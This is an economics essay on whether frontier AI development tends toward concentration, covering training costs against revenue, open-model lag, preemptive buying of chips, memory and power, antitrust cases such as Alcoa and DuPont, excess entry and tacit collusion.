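Both costs and sales have risen quickly in AI. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite estimates that the computing used to train leading models had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year over 15 years. Spending on it grew more slowly, by a factor of about 3.1 a year, because chips became cheaper. They argue that the number of developers a market of a given size can support is therefore shrinking fast. But the market is growing too, and they consider it unclear whether the required investment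 or expected future profits will rise faster.

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew roughly 21-fold between the end of 2024 and autumn 2026, to about $150 billion a year. If development costs had kept growing by a factor of 3.1 a year, they would have risen about eightfold in that time. In the simple model, the number of developers the market could hold would then have grown by about 60 per cent.

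Changes in costs are harder to track because developers usually keep their costs secret. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. At $2 an hour for a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 10²⁶ calculations cost about $140 million.

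That is close to the $130 million that Korinek and Vipra give for the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. If the cost of a leading model had grown by a factor of 3.1 each year, it would have reached $3.8 billion by 2026. Many of Anthropic's training runs therefore seem to have cost far less than the old trend implied.

There are two reasons not to generalise too far from this. Most of the year's Claude models stayed under the limit, but the largest ones may have exceeded it, as a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* points out. Anthropic also believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

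The final training run is also only part of what a developer spends. It must pay for experiments, failed runs, data and researchers as well. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, and that only a minority of this went on the final training runs of models it released. The choice of cost makes an enormous difference to the number of developers that $150 billion of yearly sales could support:

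| Yearly cost of staying at the frontier | Developers supported |
|---|---|
| $140 million | 33 |
| $5 billion | 5 |
| $15 billion | 3 |
| $50 billion | 1 |

The higher costs are more realistic for a company that wants to lead, so the model predicts a handful of frontier developers rather than dozens. This estimate is rough because real developers differ in size and the sales figure leaves out Google and other firms.

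Sales have probably grown faster than development costs since 2024, so the market could hold more frontier developers than before. For costs to have risen faster than sales, OpenAI's $5 billion in development costs would have had to grow to more than $105 billion a year, well above its revenue of about $70 billion. Korinek and Vipra note that xAI had one of the three highest-ranked models within 17 months of its founding, and they interpret this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough can enter the market.

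This could reverse if sales growth slows. If sales grew by 50 per cent a year while development costs still tripled, the number of developers the market could hold would fall by about 30 per cent each year. Developers might respond by spending less, but they could not recover what they had already spent. Korinek and Vipra also point out that no industry can grow faster than the whole economy forever, so training costs must eventually rise more slowly too.

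Tougher price competition would also reduce the number of firms. Korinek and Vipra reported in late 2024 that AI prices barely covered running costs. They compared this with Bertrand competition, in which firms selling the same product undercut each other until price equals running cost. A developer with a rival then cannot recover its entry cost, so in theory only one would enter, however large the market. Low prices in a young industry can therefore come before a fall in the number of firms, especially if investors have been covering the losses.

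### Following the leaders cheaply

Goldstein and Salib make two arguments against treating development costs as a serious barrier to entry. The first is that these costs are small compared with demand. Some people estimated that training GPT-5 might cost $1 billion, while OpenAI expected to take in more than $13 billion in 2025. If the whole market were worth $13 billion and the full cost of entry were $1 billion, the simple model would predict between three and four firms, which is a concentrated market but not a natural monopoly.

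Goldstein and Salib's second argument is that a company can wait a few months after the best model comes out, then make an equally good one for much less. They give the example of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open model from December 2024 that performed better than GPT-4. DeepSeek put its training cost at just over $5 million, while GPT-4's was more than $100 million. Critics replied that DeepSeek's figure left out the cost of the research needed to find such a cheap method. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI had research costs too, and that others can now use the method without repeating the research.

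They expect fast following to continue because the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. They compare this to a railway industry in which the cost of laying track fell at the same rate, so that the first company's head start would be worth little after a few years.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated even faster progress. They combined scores from 38 tests of 179 models into one measure of capability. They used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with computing when the training method stays the same. They attributed any improvement among leading models beyond what added computing would explain to better methods. Their central estimate is that the computing needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but the range runs from no fall to a fiftyfold fall.

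The two rates give these costs for matching a model that took $1 billion to train:

| Delay | If the cost halves every 8 months | If the cost falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $771 million | $639 million |
| 6 months | $595 million | $408 million |
| 1 year | $354 million | $167 million |
| 2 years | $125 million | $28 million |

DeepSeek V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4. If costs fall sixfold a year, a $100 million cost would have dropped to about $4 million by then, close to what DeepSeek reported. So its low cost was roughly what one would expect from a developer releasing that much later. A developer that wants to be only three months behind the leader saves much less.

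Followers can save in other ways. They can accept a slightly worse model, which may take far less computing because capability rises slowly as computing increases. They can train their model on answers from the leader's model, a method called distillation. They also know which kinds of model have worked, so they can skip many failed experiments. If OpenAI's 2024 spending is typical, skipping those experiments could save more than a cheaper final training run.

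Other evidence suggests that better methods do not help every follower equally. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. A startup with little computing power would gain less from them than a large developer. Leading developers also publish less about their methods than they did before ChatGPT.

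Better methods also depend heavily on data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with public methods and data from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model design. Any follower could have had the same gains because the datasets were public, but not if a leader had bought or created the data for itself.

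### How far behind the followers are

The best measure of fast following is how long it takes. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. For each open model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a capability index.

| Open model | Lag at release |
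|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

The best open model's lag grows between releases, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by 3 December 2026. Raschka notes that the leading companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released.

Other measurements give a similar or longer lag. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, so the longer lag may be closer to what customers experience on their own work.

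*How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek V3's lag at nearly ten months, the longest in its records for a leading open model, and shows the gap narrowing to between two and three and a half months for more recent models. DeepSeek V3, Goldstein and Salib's best example of a cheap follower, is therefore also one of the slowest. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed much faster, but its speed does not show that it was cheap to develop.

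These lags are still short enough to cast doubt on a loop that Korinek and Vipra describe, in which a developer uses its best model to build the next one sooner and so moves further ahead of its rivals. If the loop were already strong, the lag should be growing steadily, but Raschka's figures do not show that. The loop may still strengthen as AI does more of the research, and leaders could keep their best models for their own use.

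A developer with a good model also needs enough computers to run it. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling the model because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Releasing the weights let other companies supply the model, but those companies earned at least some of the revenue.

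### What buyers pay for the best model

Goldstein and Salib are right that good models soon have cheap substitutes. Whether this prevents concentration depends mainly on how much more buyers will pay for the best model than for one a few months older.

Suppose a company has AI check 100 contracts. An older model costs $1 per contract and makes 20 mistakes, while the newest makes 10. If each mistake costs $50 to fix, the newest model saves $500 in fixes, so the company would pay up to $6 per contract for it. If each mistake costs only $5 to fix, the company would pay at most $1.50 per contract. Buyers should therefore be willing to pay the most for the best model where mistakes are expensive, or where the older model cannot do the job at all.

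In Sutton's formula, the number of frontier developers the market can hold depends on how much extra development spending raises a model's value to buyers. If ten times the spending makes a model worth twice as much to them, there is room for three or four developers. If it makes the model worth only 20 per cent more, there is room for about eight.

Current prices suggest that many buyers will pay a substantial premium. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model launched at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and scored 55 on a widely used index, compared with 58 for Opus. Anthropic's revenue nonetheless kept growing quickly. Some of the premium may reflect trust, customer support, switching costs or reluctance to use a Chinese model rather than the three-point difference in score. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the frontier.

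The kind of work also matters. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, describes a market in which many people pay for the most capable model, the cost of a given task falls enormously once an open model can do it, and the best closed models then make more valuable tasks possible. Its *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain share in repetitive automated work. This division of work would help explain how the largest American developers lost so much of their share of usage on OpenRouter while OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue multiplied.

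The market for older capabilities can therefore support many suppliers, because entering it gets cheaper every month and anyone with computers can offer an open model. The frontier is more like Sutton's advertising-heavy industries, where a larger market leads each firm to spend more. Growth in AI sales should reduce concentration more among suppliers of older capabilities than among frontier developers.

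Cheap followers still limit what frontier developers can charge, even if there are only three frontier developers. In the contract example, no customer will pay more than $6 for the frontier model while the older model is available for $1. If competition among followers cuts the older model's price to 10 cents, the limit falls to $5.10.

But fast following can also reduce the number of companies willing to lead. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a model and earns $250 million a month above its running costs until a follower catches up. If that takes six months, the developer makes $500 million after recovering its investment, but if it takes three, it loses $250 million unless customers stay after the follower arrives. A shorter lag gives buyers cheaper models sooner, but it may leave the frontier to companies with enough other income to bear the losses.

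## Building ahead of demand and buying up scarce inputs

A growing market makes room for new firms, but an incumbent can expand before they enter. It may build a factory or data centre before customers need the capacity, or sign contracts for most of the chips a rival would have to buy. Economists call this preemption, and an incumbent can gain from it even if the rival would have used the factory or chips better.

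### Why an incumbent may outbid an entrant

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery explained the incentive in 1982, using patents as their example. Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million from a market, and a new patent would allow one other firm to enter, with competition leaving each firm $40 million. The entrant will pay up to $40 million for the patent, but the incumbent will pay up to $60 million, because it would lose that much if the entrant got it. The incumbent outbids the entrant even if it never uses the patent.

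The incumbent can pay more than the entrant because a monopolist earns $100 million, while two competing firms earn $80 million between them. Growth alone does not change this. If the market doubles and profits rise in proportion, the entrant's highest bid rises from $40 million to $80 million and the incumbent's from $60 million to $120 million.

But growth often creates several openings, and the incumbent has to pay to close each one. Suppose two patents would each let in one firm, and three firms would earn $22 million each. To keep both entrants out, the incumbent must pay $40 million for each patent, because either entrant would pay that much to be its only rival. That leaves the incumbent with $20 million, slightly less than the $22 million it would earn by letting both in. Buying only one patent would leave it with $18 million.

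Preemption is also less likely where several incumbents already compete. Two incumbents earning $40 million each would drop to $22 million each if a third firm entered. Neither would pay more than $18 million to prevent this, while the entrant would pay up to $22 million. Together the incumbents would lose $36 million, but each would prefer the other to pay.

An incumbent has less to lose if the entrant mainly expands the market. If the entrant would find customers whom the monopolist cannot serve, and the monopolist would keep $90 million of its $100 million, it would pay at most $10 million to keep the entrant out.

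Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, pointed out that the argument assumes nobody can sell a patent after winning it. If patents can change hands, an entrant that develops the technology more cheaply wins the race, since it can sell the patent to the incumbent. The market in the example would still end up with one firm. The original argument also leaves out luck. According to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, it describes a race in which even a tiny lead keeps a rival out. AI developers have overtaken one another too often for a small lead to offer that much protection.

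### Building before customers arrive

In 1979, Curtis Eaton and Richard Lipsey applied similar reasoning to growing markets. Suppose a town has one supermarket, and a second would cost $1 million a year to run. The second would earn $50 a year from each resident before those costs, so an entrant would open it once the town had 20,000 people. If the incumbent opened it, half the customers would come from its first store, so the second would add only $25 per resident to its earnings. If no rival were likely to enter, the incumbent would wait until the town had 40,000 people.

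The threat of entry makes the incumbent build just before the population reaches 20,000. The new store then reduces the incumbent's profit by $500,000 a year, but an entrant's store would have taken the same amount from the first store and forced down prices as well. Shoppers get a second supermarket sooner, but the same company owns both, so the stores don't compete. In a town that had stopped growing at 15,000 people, the incumbent would have had no reason to build.

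Preemption works only if the incumbent cannot easily close the new store. Kenneth Judd showed in 1985 that if an entrant opens next door anyway, the price war would also draw customers away from the incumbent's first store, so the incumbent might prefer to close the second. Sunk costs make preemption more credible because they give a firm less to gain by leaving.

If no firm has a head start, they may all try to preempt one another. McDevitt (2022) modelled firms choosing when and where to enter a growing market and found that the threat of preemption makes them enter too early, which uses up much of the profit they were competing for. The large technology companies may be in this position with AI data centres, each building early because it fears the others will build first. If so, customers could get cheap computing for some years.

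Successful preemption is hard to establish in real markets. A 1981 study of supermarket locations seemed to support Eaton and Lipsey, but *Testing for Market Preemption using Sequential Location Data* disputes its methods and finds that the data do not support its conclusion. *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry* (Lieberman, 1987) examines 38 chemical product industries and finds that incumbents rarely built excess capacity to deter entry, and that entrants and incumbents generally invested in similar ways.

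*Postentry Investment and Market Structure in the Chemical Processing Industries* (Lieberman, 1987), a companion paper on 39 chemical products, found that incumbents in concentrated industries did invest faster after a newcomer entered, but cut back to make room when another incumbent expanded. Chemical plants, much like data centres, are large, costly and hard to repurpose, so this is useful evidence for AI. It suggests that an entrant should worry at least as much about how incumbents will respond as about what they have already built.

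### Alcoa and DuPont

American authorities have twice had to decide whether building for future demand was illegal, first in a case about aluminium. Alcoa's patents gave it a monopoly until 1909, and it remained the only American producer of new aluminium for decades afterwards. According to Judge Learned Hand's opinion in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), Alcoa made less than 42 million pounds in 1912 and about 327 million in 1934. Its output therefore grew by roughly 10 per cent a year, yet no other company made new aluminium in the United States during that time.

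Alcoa argued that it had only served its customers well. Hand accepted that it might have done nothing else wrong after 1912, but held that it had unlawfully monopolised the market. He wrote that nothing had forced it to keep adding capacity before others entered, or "to face every newcomer with new capacity already geared into a great organization". He also rejected the defence that Alcoa's profits were modest, at about 10 per cent a year on its capital.

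The second case concerned titanium dioxide, the white pigment in paint and paper. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Decisions* (1980) describes how DuPont, which had about 30 per cent of the American market in 1972, planned to capture most of the market's future growth. DuPont could use a cheaper ore than its rivals and had much lower costs. It aimed for 56 per cent of the market by 1980 and possibly 65 per cent by 1985. Expanding its existing plants would add about 245,000 tons of yearly capacity, and a large new plant at De Lisle, Mississippi, would meet roughly the rest of the expected growth in demand.

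DuPont's planners calculated the price above which rivals would build new plants, and noted that the company's well-publicised plans had made rivals hesitate. DuPont also refused to license its process. The FTC's lawyers argued that the whole strategy made sense only if it led to a monopoly.

The expected growth did not arrive. Demand was no higher in 1977 than in 1972, so the 80,000 tons DuPont added to its yearly sales came from its competitors. DuPont had planned to win new demand, but in a fixed market its expansion became business stealing. Its share reached 43 per cent in 1978, well short of the 52 per cent it had planned.

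The commissioners dismissed the complaint. They found that DuPont's forecasts had been reasonable, that De Lisle was no larger than an efficient plant needed to be, and that there was no evidence DuPont had sold below cost. DuPont's low costs would have justified the expansion even if it could never raise prices later. The commissioners said the result might have been different if DuPont had sold below cost, announced plants it did not mean to build or tied customers to contracts for everything they needed. They also refused to require a smaller plant, because that would have penalised DuPont for its better technology.

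Alcoa and DuPont both built plants for customers they expected to have, but Alcoa had held more than 90 per cent of its market for decades, while DuPont began with 30 per cent. DuPont was also charged with attempted monopoly, which requires proof of a specific intent to monopolise. The FTC considered whether DuPont's new capacity was efficient and matched expected demand, questions that Hand had barely addressed in his opinion. An AI company with a third of its market and careful forecasts of demand would look much more like DuPont than Alcoa.

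### Raising a rival's costs

An incumbent can also make it harder for rivals to buy the inputs they need. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, argued that this is often a better strategy than selling at a loss. A rival with higher costs soon produces less, so the incumbent can immediately raise its price or gain market share. The incumbent doesn't have to bankrupt the rival or hold larger cash reserves. The strategy is profitable if the incumbent can raise its price by more than its own average cost rises.

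Alcoa had used a simple form of this strategy in its early years. Making aluminium takes a lot of electricity, and at least three of Alcoa's contracts barred power companies from supplying other aluminium producers. A 1912 court decree prohibited several such restrictions. *Exclusion and Antitrust* also describes an allegation that Alcoa paid some utilities just to withhold power from its rivals, without buying any electricity from them.

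A firm may also buy more of an input than it needs. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1987) calls this "overbuying". Suppose only 100,000 AI accelerators are available this year. Each rents for $20,000 and lets a developer sell $30,000 of AI services. An incumbent rents 70,000 on fixed-price contracts, and an entrant rents the other 30,000. The incumbent then outbids the entrant for 10,000 accelerators at $24,000 each, and the entrant must pay the same price for the 20,000 it keeps. If the incumbent leaves the extra accelerators idle, the supply of AI services falls by 10 per cent, and we assume the price of those services rises by 20 per cent.

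| The incumbent's choice | Incumbent's profit | Entrant's profit | Price of one chip's services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not buy the extra chips | $700 million | $300 million | $30,000 |
| Buys them and leaves them idle | $880 million | $240 million | $36,000 |
| Buys them and uses them | $760 million | $120 million | $30,000 |

The incumbent earns most by leaving the extra chips idle, because it can then charge more for the services of the 70,000 it already had. This depends on its old contracts. If it had to pay the new price for all 80,000 chips, its profit would fall to $600 million, and overbuying would be unprofitable. The incumbent would also have to buy again whenever suppliers made more chips.

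The entrant does worst when the incumbent uses the extra chips. Buyers lose nothing at first when this happens, and an authority would see two firms competing for the same chips. But if the entrant needs 25,000 chips to cover its costs over the long run, it may have to leave the market whether the incumbent uses the extra chips or not, and buyers would then depend on the incumbent.

The idea that incumbents buy inputs to exclude rivals has critics. Coate and Kleit accept that raising rivals' costs can work in theory, but they found that the facts of two well-known cases did not fit the theory and concluded that its practical uses are "extremely limited". In the conference volume *Strategy, Predation, and Antitrust Analysis*, Salop (1981) reported that Gilbert was similarly cautious and thought exclusionary patenting was so hard to identify that authorities should be slow to act. In a commentary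 in the same volume, Richard Craswell extended Gilbert's analysis to scarce resources such as mineral deposits.

### Chips, memory and power

Demand for AI products is growing quickly, but many of the inputs are scarce for now. How much a shortage matters depends partly on the input's share of total cost. Akimitsu argues that for the most concentrated inputs, the danger is losing the supply rather than paying more for it. If packaging made up $1,000 of the cost of a $30,000 accelerator, doubling its price would raise the total by only about 3 per cent, but the accelerator could not be made without it. For these inputs, a contract that gives one buyer priority could hurt an entrant much more than a high price. But computing power is a large part of an AI developer's costs, so a high price for it hurts an entrant too.

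Early in 2026, Amazon said it expected to invest about $200 billion that year, Google's parent Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion, much of it for AI. Companies that depend on these platforms are also making large commitments. Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments total $900.9 billion, or about eleven years of revenue at its October 2026 rate.

Memory chips were already scarce before 2026 began. In October 2025, OpenAI announced preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix with a target of 900,000 wafers a month, around 40 per cent of world output according to news reports. SK Hynix said the same month that it had sold all the memory it could make in 2026. In December, Micron, the third large producer, said it would close its consumer memory business to supply bigger customers. OpenAI, an entrant only three years earlier, may therefore have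 made memory scarcer for everyone else.

Electricity shortages are mostly local. Marciniak (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that a country may have enough power while a particular region lacks the lines and substations to deliver it. In parts of West London, where data centres had taken up much of the capacity, some housing developers learned in 2022 that they might have to wait until 2037 for a connection. The network allocated capacity to whoever applied first, so early applicants could block later ones.

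In Ireland, data centres' share of electricity demand rose from 5 per cent in 2015 to 22 per cent in 2024. New data centres must now provide generation or storage to match the power they may draw. The rule protects the grid, but it also imposes a cost on newcomers that data centres already connected may have avoided.

Specialist staff are scarce too. OpenAI's chief executive said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. A company can bid up pay for researchers, but it cannot stockpile them as it can chips, because researchers can resign and California does not enforce most contracts that would stop them from joining a rival.

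### Cloud companies that own part of their customers

Cloud companies also invest in the developers that rent their computers. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27 per cent of it, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic and sell it computing power. In February 2026, Amazon also invested in OpenAI.

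These arrangements give cloud companies several ways to influence competition. Marciniak points out that they can reserve scarce processors for themselves while supplying, investing in and competing with the same developers. A cloud company that owns part of two rival developers also gains less when one takes customers from the other. Stucke and Ezrachi's *Antitrust & AI supply chains* describes a competitive industry as one in which no firm operates on more than one layer. That is too strict as a general test, since a company that designs chips for its own data centres may simply be cutting its costs.

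The large developers have become less dependent on any single cloud company. In OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation, Microsoft gave up its right to be first in line to supply OpenAI's computing, and a few days later OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon. A startup with a small order has much less choice, and it may have to wait because its supplier has promised the capacity to a developer that the supplier partly owns.

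### Telling preemption from real demand

Much of this buying may have an innocent explanation. Customers want more AI than companies can supply, as Moonshot found with Kimi K3. A developer that expects its sales to triple has to order chips and power before it has the customers, because new factories and power lines take years to build.

Suppliers also need purchase commitments before they build. Suppose a memory factory costs $20 billion and would earn $30 billion if AI demand lasts but only $6 billion if it doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The factory would earn $18 billion on average, which is less than it costs, so the manufacturer does not build it. If a developer guarantees $22 billion of purchases, the factory goes ahead. The developer may take all the factory's output for the first few years, but this takes no memory from anyone else, since the factory would not otherwise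 have been built, and it may later supply entrants too. Investments by cloud companies can have a similar effect, as Microsoft's investment in OpenAI did after ChatGPT's launch.

A long contract for a factory's existing output is more worrying, because it takes away supply that others could have bought. Several other facts would help to distinguish preemption from real demand:

| Fact to check | Suggests real demand | Suggests preemption |
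|---|---|---|
| Source of supply | The contract pays for new capacity | The contract takes existing output |
| Use | The buyer runs the chips as soon as it can | Chips sit idle although power and customers are available |
| Forecasts | Orders match the buyer's own forecasts | Orders are well above those forecasts |
| Contract terms | The supplier may sell the rest to anyone | The supplier must refuse or delay rivals |
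| Surplus | The buyer rents out what it does not need | The buyer refuses profitable offers for it |
| Profit | The purchase pays even if rivals stay | The purchase pays only if rivals shrink or leave |

None of these facts alone is enough to show that a company plans to exclude a rival. Chips can also sit idle because of a power shortage, for example. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company might have chips in storage because it lacked the power to run them.

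Real demand explains the public evidence on chips and memory better than a deliberate effort to exclude rivals. Several incumbents are bidding against one another, so a company that paid to keep a startup out would share the benefit with its competitors. Some of the largest buyers were also new entrants themselves until recently. But the contracts are mostly private, and a clause giving one customer priority could matter more than how much that customer spends. Sites with a grid connection deserve closer attention, because holding a place in the connection queue can cost far less than storing chips.

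Fast growth makes preemption harder to prove. The government also accused Alcoa of buying bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium, and sites for hydroelectric power to keep them from competitors. The Second Circuit held that such purchases were innocent if Alcoa honestly believed it would need them. Alcoa had not fully used some of the power sites, but its output had grown so much that the court considered this weak evidence of a plan to exclude competitors. Similarly, a firm that orders five times as many chips as it uses has no obvious excuse in a fixed market, but could need that many within four years if its sales are growing 50 per cent a year.

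## How large the harm is in fixed and growing markets

The harm done by a firm with market power depends on how buyers respond to a higher price. Consider two markets in which each unit costs $4 to supply. In the first, 60 buyers each value the product at $10 and buy exactly one. In the second, buyers differ in how much they value it. Nobody buys at $10, and each $1 cut in price adds ten sales, so the price at which they will buy Q units is 10 − Q/10 dollars.

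If competition pushes the price down to $4, buyers take 60 units in either market. A monopolist in the first market charges $10 and still sells 60 units, so buyers lose $360, all of which becomes its profit. In the second market, its most profitable price is $7, at which it sells 30 units and makes $90. Buyers lose that $90 plus a deadweight loss of $45, which is what they would have gained from the 30 units they no longer buy.

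| Market | Moves from buyers to the seller | Deadweight loss | Buyers' total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand does not respond to price | $360 | $0 | $360 |
| Demand responds to price | $90 | $45 | $135 |

If demand doesn't respond to price at all, the whole harm is a transfer from buyers to the monopolist. Someone who judges by consumer welfare will find the first monopoly much worse, while someone who judges by total welfare will object only to the second.

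Whether demand responds to price is separate from whether it grows over time. A town with a stable population may buy the same number of restaurant meals every year, but fewer if restaurants raise their prices. Demand for dialysis rises as a population ages, but hardly falls when the price goes up. A market can therefore be fixed over time and still have a large deadweight loss. Demand for AI models seems to be intermediate in its response to price, with a market elasticity probably below 1 but well above zero.

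A transfer can also turn into waste if firms spend money to get a share of it. *Free entry and social inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) illustrates this with a cartel that any firm can join. Suppose each firm must spend $60 to set up in the first market, and all members charge $10. Firms join until six of them share the $360, all of which has gone on set-up costs. One firm could have served every buyer, so the $300 spent by the other five is wasted.

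### When another rival adds little

Mankiw and Whinston also showed that a market can attract too many firms even when they compete. Their result applies when firms have set-up costs, sell the same product and charge more than their running costs, and when each new firm causes the others to sell less. They judge by total welfare, and assume that the government can limit the number of firms but not control their prices. For a small entrant, the gain to society is then roughly:

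entrant's profit − (sales lost by existing firms × their margin per sale)

The entrant looks only at its own profit, so it may enter even when the gain to society is negative.

Suppose three firms share the second market, each choosing how much to produce, and a firm must pay $5.63 to set up. Each sells 15 units at $5.50. If a fourth firm enters, it sells 12 units, but the other three each sell three fewer, so only three of its sales are new to the market. Those three units are worth about $4 more to buyers than they cost to supply, and this gain is less than the set-up cost. The fourth firm still makes a profit of almost $9, because it also earns a margin on the nine sales it takes from the others. Firms keep entering until there are seven.

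| Firms | Price | Buyers' gain | Profits after set-up costs | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $5.50 | $101 | $51 | $152 |
| 4 | $5.20 | $115 | $35 | $150 |
| 7 | $4.75 | $138 | $0 | $138 |

With lower set-up costs, 13 firms may enter where five would be best, or 26 where eight would be best. This weakens the case for helping entrants in a fixed market, where they take most of their sales from rivals. The case is weakest in the first market, where an entrant creates no new sales. But buyers gain from every additional firm in the table, so an authority that judges by consumer welfare would welcome all seven.

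Growth alone does not remove the problem, since an entrant can take sales from rivals whose sales are still rising. Growth helps more when existing firms cannot serve the new demand, for example because they are short of chips. As a market grows relative to its set-up costs, excess entry also wastes a smaller share of the potential gains from trade, falling from 7.8 per cent when three firms would be best to 3.8 per cent when eight would be.

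The result can reverse if entrants sell something different. A new kind of product gives buyers value that its maker doesn't fully collect, so too few firms may enter. Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras (2014), in *Free entry versus socially optimal entry*, also found that entry is always too low when it leads existing firms to sell more. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting*, an early attempt to measure the problem, used data from 135 American cities. It found that having too many stations caused stations and advertisers a large loss, but it didn't count what listeners gained from the extra choice.

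A monopoly is also an exception. Mankiw and Whinston proved that, under their conditions, free entry leaves a market at most one firm short of the best number, but that one firm can matter a lot. Suppose a second firm in the $7 monopoly market would start a price war that brought the price down to $4. The second firm could never recover its set-up cost, so it stays out, and the market keeps losing $45 of the $180 it could be worth to buyers. The argument therefore supports not subsidising a seventh AI developer whose model is much like the other six, but it does little to justify tolerating a monopoly.

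### How growth multiplies the harm

Growth increases the harm from market power, but how much depends on the source of the growth. In the second market, the monopolist could double its sales because there are twice as many buyers, or because the product has improved and each unit is worth $6 more to its buyer.

| Second market | Units sold | Monopoly price | Moves to the seller | Deadweight loss |
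|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | $7 | $90 | $45 |
| Twice as many buyers | 60 | $7 | $180 | $90 |
| Each unit worth $6 more | 60 | $10 | $360 | $180 |

Doubling the number of buyers doubles the total harm, though no individual buyer is worse off than before. When the product becomes more valuable, the harm quadruples. Much of the growth in AI spending seems to come from better models and new uses, so it is closer to the last row. But some of the extra profit may be a fair reward for improving the product, so not all of it should be counted as harm.

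To compare harms that last for many years, economists convert future losses into today's money. If a monopoly costs buyers H at the end of the first year, the loss then grows at a rate g, and r is the yearly discount rate, the total is:

H/(1 + r) + H(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + H(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + … = H/(r − g)

At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the harm from a permanent monopoly totals 10H in a fixed market and 20H in one that grows 5 per cent a year. These totals are sensitive to the discount rate, and at 7 per cent they rise to about 14H and 50H.

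The formula works only if g is below r. AI revenue has grown much faster than any normal discount rate, but it cannot do so forever. If the annual loss grows by 50 per cent a year for five years and then stays level, the total loss, discounted at 10 per cent a year, is about 56H. More than four fifths of that comes after growth has stopped. A monopoly that forms during a boom may therefore do most of its damage in the mature market that follows.

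These calculations assume that the monopoly lasts equally long in both markets, but growth may also attract a rival that ends it. Suppose a monopoly in a growing market has a constant chance of ending each year. If that chance is g/(1 + g), it exactly offsets the growth, and the expected loss stays at H every year, the same as under a permanent monopoly in a fixed market.

| Yearly growth | Average life at which the harm equals that of a permanent monopoly in a fixed market |
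|---|---|
| 5% | 21 years |
| 20% | 6 years |
| 50% | 3 years |

If the monopoly in the fixed market would last ten years on average, one in a market growing by 50 per cent a year must last no more than two and a half years to do as little harm. Growth therefore reduces the total harm only if it greatly shortens the monopoly's life.

### Tacit collusion

Several firms can do as much harm as a monopolist if they all keep their prices high. When they manage this without an explicit agreement, economists call it tacit collusion. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, explain when it can last. If N equal firms sell the same product at the monopoly price, each earns 1/N of the profit in every period. A firm that slightly undercuts the others earns the whole profit once, but then the others cut their prices too and nobody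 earns anything. If d is the value today of a dollar in the next period, and profits grow at a rate g per period, the firms can keep colluding if:

d(1 + g) ≥ 1 − 1/N

With four firms, the right-hand side is 0.75. If d is 0.7 and the market is fixed, the left-hand side is 0.7, so collusion breaks down. If profits grow 10 per cent per period, the left-hand side is 0.77, and collusion can last. Suppose the monopoly profit is $100 million in the first period. A firm that keeps its price high can expect profits with a present value of $83 million without growth and $109 million with it, while undercutting is worth $100 million in both cases. The size of the market does not affect whether collusion can last, because it changes the value of both options by the same proportion.

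For a given number of firms, collusion is easier in a growing market. But growth also attracts entrants, and a fifth firm would raise the required value from 0.75 to 0.8, so collusion would break down again. Even the prospect of entry can be enough. If there is a 5 per cent chance each period that a newcomer with a better product will drive out the existing firms, future profits are worth 5 per cent less to them, and the left-hand side falls from 0.77 to 0.73, below the required 0.75. Ivaldi and colleagues suggest that this is why courts and the Commission have often regarded growth as an obstacle to collusion. They expect growth to help collusion mainly where a barrier such as a patent keeps entrants out.

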